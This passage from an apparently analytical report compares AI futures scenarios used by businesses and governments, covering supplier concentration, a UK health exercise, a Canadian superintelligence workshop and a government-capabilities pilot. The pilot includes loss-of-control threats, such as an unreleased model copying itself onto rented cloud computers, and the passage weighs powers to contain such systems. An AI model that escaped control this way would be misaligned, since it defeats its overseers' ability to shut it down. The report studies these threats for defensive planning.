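Price enters the method only where Yee and colleagues count the cost of technology relative to labour among the influences on adoption. High prices in a concentrated market might therefore slow adoption and reduce the total. But adoption also depends on labour laws, customers' attitudes, workers' skills and the time firms need to integrate AI, and a reader can't change the price while holding the rest constant. A firm that has reorganised its work around AI may also keep using it after a price rise, because going back would cost even more. In that case, the firm's adoption rate stays the same while its profit goes to the supplier.

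The supplier's location matters more outside the United States. *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to ten European countries and finds that automation could be worth up to $1.9 trillion there by 2030, or significantly less if adoption is gradual. When a Polish or Spanish employer pays an American AI company, the money leaves the country, as it does from Britain in Transformation Economy, whereas an American employer's payment stays in the United States. A European finance ministry could therefore see adoption rise as planned and still collect less tax on the resulting profits than it had hoped.

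### How PwC turns adoption into growth

PwC goes further and estimates the effect on GDP. It first simulates companies that use AI responsibly, typically or recklessly, and varies the mix by scenario. In Trust-Based Transformation, about two-thirds of companies are fully responsible, while in Turbulent Times about two-thirds do only what the law requires. The simulation produces adoption rates for each region and sector.

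PwC then assumes that adopting AI raises productivity by 33% in Trust-Based Transformation, 17% in a middle scenario called Tense Transition, and 1% in Turbulent Times. It also assumes that for every ten human tasks AI automates, companies create 12, 10 or 8 new ones, respectively. These figures go into a model of world trade and production, together with assumptions about climate policy. PwC's *The leader's guide to value in motion* reports that between 2023 and 2035, AI adds 14.7 percentage points to world growth in the best scenario, 7.7 in the middle one and 0.8 in the worst.

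The best result is about 1.9 times the middle one, and the productivity assumption behind it is larger by about the same ratio (this report's calculation). Most of the gap between those two worlds therefore seems to come from PwC's productivity assumptions. The 33% figure reflects both the "democratisation" of AI and its responsible use, so a reader can't separate the benefit of wide access from that of responsible use.

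PwC acknowledges that its simulated companies don't interact, so the simulation doesn't capture competition directly. No supplier in it can raise prices at a customer's expense. The regions that adopt AI quickly have the most to gain. In the Trust-Based Transformation scenario, PwC finds that real earnings could be 13–15% above the baseline in Western Europe and Asia-Pacific, compared with 6–10% in Africa and Latin America. Western Europe does well in this simulation because it uses AI, regardless of who owns the AI models. If its firms rented nearly all their AI from a few American companies, some of the gain might go to those companies' shareholders instead of European workers.

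### One adoption rate, two markets

An invented example shows how much a fixed adoption rate can leave out. Suppose an insurer automates 27% of its work hours and saves $10 million a year in wages, or $50 million over five years. It can rent a closed model on one-year contracts, rent it at a fixed price for five years, or host an open-weight model itself.

In a competitive market, open models stay close to the frontier and rental prices halve after the first year. In a concentrated market, open models fall behind and the supplier triples its price after the first year. Self-hosting costs more in the concentrated market because staff have to correct more of the weaker open model's mistakes.

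| Option | Cost in competitive market | Cost in concentrated market | Net saving in competitive market | Net saving in concentrated market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts | $6m | $26m | $44m | $24m |
| Five-year fixed price | $12m | $12m | $38m | $38m |
| Self-hosting | $9m | $13m | $41m | $37m |

A calculation like the one Yee and colleagues use would give $50 million in all six cases. But the insurer's best option changes from one-year contracts to the fixed price, and its regret is $14 million if it chooses one-year contracts and the market turns out to be concentrated. Self-hosting is never the best option but is always within $3 million of it.

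The insurer couldn't tell from adoption figures that it had signed the wrong contract. Even at the tripled price, it pays $6 million a year for AI that saves $10 million, so it keeps using the AI exactly as before. A survey would record the same successful adoption in both markets.

The table also omits the risk of losing access altogether. In The Age of Displacement, outages and geopolitical restrictions on AI disrupt whole economies. As with the hospital whose supplier might leave, even a modest risk of this could make self-hosting the better choice, since the five-year contract has an advantage of only $1 million over self-hosting in the concentrated market.

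### What adoption scenarios can test

Businesses have good reason to think about adoption, because a firm can decide how much AI to use but can do little about how many companies sell it. Adoption is also the main obstacle for many firms. Yee and colleagues report that in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its software in the cloud, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s. Better access to AI wouldn't help a company much if it takes 20 years to adopt technology it can already buy. Staff training and better data may also help in either market, as training helped the hospital in the earlier example.

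Many executives may not consider market structure their concern. In a 2024 World Economic Forum survey of more than 10,000 executives, 24% expected AI to increase concentration across industries, while 54% expected it to displace jobs.

But the fact that a firm can't choose the market's structure is a reason to include it in the scenarios. A firm needs to test its options, including its own adoption of AI, against conditions it doesn't control, such as other firms' adoption. The insurer can't decide how quickly its rivals automate, and a scenario where they move fast might well persuade it to do the same. A business set should therefore cover both adoption across the economy and the market for AI.

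PwC, Deloitte and McKinsey all sell advice on adopting AI, and PwC offers clients its own system for running AI agents, according to Trade Magazin's *PwC Value in Motion*. The firms benefit if readers see adoption as their most important decision. The McKinsey Global Institute says that McKinsey's partners fund it and that no business or government commissions its work.

A firm can use these sets to decide how many people to train, which work to redesign and where to keep human checks. The sets don't test its choice of supplier, the length of its contract or whether it should run its own model. Nor do they test whether it should pay for software that works with several models, or keep enough experienced staff to do the work if the AI becomes too expensive. A finance director could cover these decisions by taking one adoption rate from any of the sets and working out the firm's costs if prices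 fell, if they tripled, and if the supplier cut off access.

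## What happened when planners used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Planners' use of a scenario set is only weak evidence that it helped them, because a department can hold a workshop and then keep its existing plan, or change the plan and end up worse off.

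### The health department's exercise

Few users of AI scenarios have published as clear a purpose as the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) did in a contract notice. The department awarded Frazer-Nash Consultancy £50,000 to find out whether Britain has the capabilities to transform health care with AI while keeping its strategic autonomy, and to define two or three actions. The department expected decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months to have lasting effects.

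According to the Government Office for Science, the department kept the framework of critical uncertainties but treated high AI capability as given, and wanted to know how Britain would deploy advanced AI, govern it and get value from it. It redefined access to mean the infrastructure and ability to deploy AI at scale, and the dependence this creates. It then chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because all three assume advanced AI and so reveal pressures on the health system. The team extended each story further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were credible.

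The table compares the published scores of all five scenarios with those of the three the department kept. The department rewrote the stories, so its versions may vary more than the table shows.

| Factor | Range in all five scenarios | Range in the three kept |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Distribution | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Security | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Adoption | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
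| Labour displacement | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Global cooperation | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The department's assumption about capability was reasonable, and AI's progress since then supports it. But in the British set, open-weight models nearly match closed ones only in Open Frontier, where progress is slow, so when the department dropped the slow-progress scenarios, it also dropped the most open one. It kept the two scenarios that match on capability, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so it could still compare a market of several US suppliers with a market of two.

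The health department's choice of scenarios narrowed the range of adoption even more than the range of distribution. The department dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios where public opposition or cultural expectations deter some uses of AI in health care. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI-driven diagnosis and treatment improve care for many patients. A health department might well want to know what happens to its plans if patients or doctors refuse to use the technology, and the two dropped scenarios show this most directly.

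The new definition of access causes a different problem. The department can't control how many companies sell good models or how far open-weight models trail them, but whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the computers and staff to run AI depends largely on what the government pays for. The department also redefined global cooperation to include whether Britain builds or buys its AI, which is close to the decision it was studying. A scenario in which the NHS already has its own infrastructure can't be used to test whether building it was wise, because the scenario begins after that choice.

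Open Frontier would have been a useful test of the department's interest in autonomy, because in that scenario Britain gains some independence without building much itself. A large investment in British models might look essential in Transformation Economy but wasteful in Open Frontier. Without this scenario, the department also had less chance to see how hospitals would cope if criminals used the same models that gave hospitals their independence.

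The hospital's invented payoffs show how the missing world could affect a choice. If the payoffs change linearly along the distribution axis, from the closed world's values at a score of 1 to the open world's at 5, the contract for foreign frontier models is best at 1. The short contract with flexible software ties with it at 2 and is best at 3. Building on open-weight models is best only above about 4.2 (this report's calculation), so a planner who considered only scores from 1 to 3 would never see a world where that option is best.

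The department could have covered this case without changing its assumption about capability by adding a fourth story, a version of Augmented Growth in which open-weight models are close to the frontier. It doesn't appear to have published the two or three actions it commissioned, so outsiders can't tell whether the exercise changed its plans.

The NHS has also borrowed scenarios from outside government. Health Education England's *Scenarios to Support and Inform* uses the Royal Society of Arts' "Four Futures of Work", which include a "Big Tech" version of 2035. In that scenario, rapid automation has left jobs in short supply, and technology giants suppress dissent. It combines fast progress with corporate power, so planners can't use it to tell which of them matters. It may still be good enough for planning how to train doctors, who would need to work with AI diagnosis whoever owned it,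 but it would not be good enough for a decision about suppliers.

### A Canadian workshop on national security

Canadian officials took part in an exercise that varied who controls the most capable AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on this one-day workshop. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted it in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

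The scenarios combine five paths for AI capability, two levels of human control over AI, and three possible numbers of frontier developers (many, a few or one). The organisers developed five of the 30 combinations into scenarios. In Hypercompetition, two or more companies or states have superintelligence that they can control. In Hyperpower, only one does. These two scenarios form a matched pair at the highest level of capability. Neither British set from 2026 contains such a pair, nor does the health department's version.

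The main danger in Hypercompetition is a catastrophic war between the owners, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international agreements to reduce that risk. In Hyperpower, the owner could become a global tyrant, so they want checks and balances strong enough to stop a small group from taking over the system, perhaps by placing it under an international body whose members include rival military powers.

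Both responses start with international cooperation, so a Canadian diplomat could begin work without knowing how many developers there will be. The number matters more for deciding what to negotiate, because a treaty to prevent escalation between two rivals would do little to restrain a single owner with no rival.

For Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest putting AI companies under democratic state control before they create superintelligence, but also list nationalisation and forced mergers among the causes of a more concentrated frontier. A government that took control by merging its companies could therefore reduce the danger of a private takeover while making Hyperpower more likely. Officials can see this trade-off by comparing the two scenarios, although the report recommends preparing for all the scenarios at once because the costs are modest compared with the stakes.

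Hypercompetition also has two versions with different owners. In one, five companies have superintelligence and some governments may answer to them. In the other, the US and Chinese governments have one system each. The two versions separate private from state ownership better than most scenario sets do, but the number of systems also changes from five to two, so an official comparing them can't be sure whether a danger comes from the kind of owner or the number of owners.

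The workshop's materials are less useful to an official concerned with ordinary users, because every scenario assumes that AI below the frontier will be available to many more people, possibly almost everyone. As in the 2026 British set, the two slower scenarios have many developers in many countries, while the controllable superintelligence belongs to one or a few owners, so no scenario combines slow progress with a single developer.

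The resulting report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the participants or their organisations. It shows that Canadian security officials considered what to do about different owners of superintelligence, but not that the Canadian government adopted any of the recommendations.

### From scenarios to government capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use scenarios to list what a government must be able to do. Their August 2026 pilot was a research project, so it shows how an official might use scenarios, but not that any official has. It covers four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

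One of the pilot's yes-or-no axes records whether access to a dangerous AI capability, or its deployment, is concentrated or diffuse. This axis applies to every kind of threat except concentration of power. The axes for that threat are whether someone intends the outcome, whether they have authority to use AI that way, and whether AI acts without human approval. The concentrated-or-diffuse axis gave the pilot a way to show how diffusion changes what a government needs.

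The team defined a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or restoring infrastructure. For each scenario, raters asked whether the capability would be relevant, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored how much it would help and how much harm it would do, each from 1 to 3. For example, if a company's unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, the ability to shut down those computers would be relevant, but a government that had to pass a law first might be too late.

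In 62% of the ratings for loss of control, a government would need a capability that it couldn't improvise. This was the highest share for any threat, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. None of the 13 was indispensable in Winning the AGI Race, a concentration-of-power scenario.

Needs varied about as much within each kind of threat as between kinds. Mengesha and colleagues take this as a sign that the axes matter more to planners than the threat labels. That is plausible, but the variation doesn't show that the concentration axis matters, because intent, autonomy or the details of individual stories could also produce it. The published results are broken down by threat and partly by severity, but not by concentration.

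The missing comparison between concentrated and diffuse scenarios would be simple to make. A complete design would have 12 of each across the three threats that use this axis, though a few pairs may be incomplete because the library has 28 scenarios (29 in one chart) instead of 32. An obvious capability to check is containing AI deployment, which counts as decisive at acceptable cost in 32% of scenarios, more than any other rated capability. If nearly all of those scenarios were concentrated, a government that expected strong open-weight models would have reason to spend more on defences and less on powers to switch systems off.

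Most decision rules give similar priorities, but this finding also needs some caution because the agreement comes partly from a shared test of effectiveness. Four of the five rules require only that a capability help at least moderately, and they add different conditions about harm, necessity or severity. The fifth accepts only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, and produces a different ranking. The ability to mobilise institutions, which leads under most of the other rules, meets this stricter standard in only 4% of scenarios. A government could still use the agreement to justify naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which Mengesha and colleagues recommend and which should cost little.

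The team also checked its scenarios against the five British worlds and found that each could occur in at least two of them, counting a weakened version as half. Most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, which rules out the majority of the scenarios. The check is useful for showing that the crises aren't far outside what the British government considers possible, but it is a poor test of diffusion, because a scenario could pass by fitting Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the two most concentrated worlds, and still be impossible in Open Frontier.

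All these results come from members of the team, who rated only a fifth of the capabilities on their list. They favoured severe scenarios, so the concentrated and diffuse ones may not be equally severe. A full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements, and no government should base its spending decisions on the pilot.

### A small public engagement

Members of the public, as well as officials, have worked with the scenarios. For the 2023 set, GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks, with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to explore how members of the public saw the five futures. The researchers asked about risks, opportunities and plausibility, and what might lead to a better outcome. GO-Science acknowledges that the work was smaller and faster than it would have liked, and experts told it that a large public dialogue was still needed.

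Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI became. They found risks easier to imagine than benefits. They held government and regulators responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs, and expected organisations that use AI to follow the rules and behave ethically.

GO-Science's main findings include little about who should own AI, and they don't report participants' views on control by large companies or on open access. GO-Science does describe openness as a trade-off in its own analysis, since open models might speed up innovation and weaken market concentration but would also let anyone adapt a powerful system.

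Even a clear preference among the five stories would have been hard to interpret, because the two open worlds in the 2023 set have the lowest safety scores. People who put safety first would probably prefer a closed world, but they might choose differently if offered an open one with good safeguards. An official who wanted to know how much openness people would give up for safety would have to show them that world too.

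### When scenarios do change a plan

US officials derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats, and the scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

British planners also prepared for the crisis they expected, and the damage came from one they had left out. They focused on an influenza pandemic, which was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

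AI scenarios could mislead a government in the same way if it took them seriously. A government that chose which capabilities to build using only scenarios where a few companies control AI would probably emphasise negotiating with those companies and switching off their systems. It might neglect the defences that hospitals and small firms would need once strong models were free to download. The gaps in a scenario set therefore matter more when planners use it to allocate money than when they use it to start a discussion.

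General research on scenario planning hasn't established whether such exercises improve decisions. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe mixed evidence on biases, and people can find an exercise useful without making better decisions afterwards. A single good or bad outcome also proves little, because a sensible hedge can turn out to be unnecessary.

A department could learn more by writing down which option it prefers, and why, both before and after it reads the scenarios. This would show whether the exercise changed the choice, though not whether the change was right. The Government Office for Science could test what Open Frontier adds by randomly assigning some policy teams all five scenarios and others only the three that the health department kept. If both groups chose the same contracts and security budgets, leaving out Open Frontier would have made little difference to those decisions.
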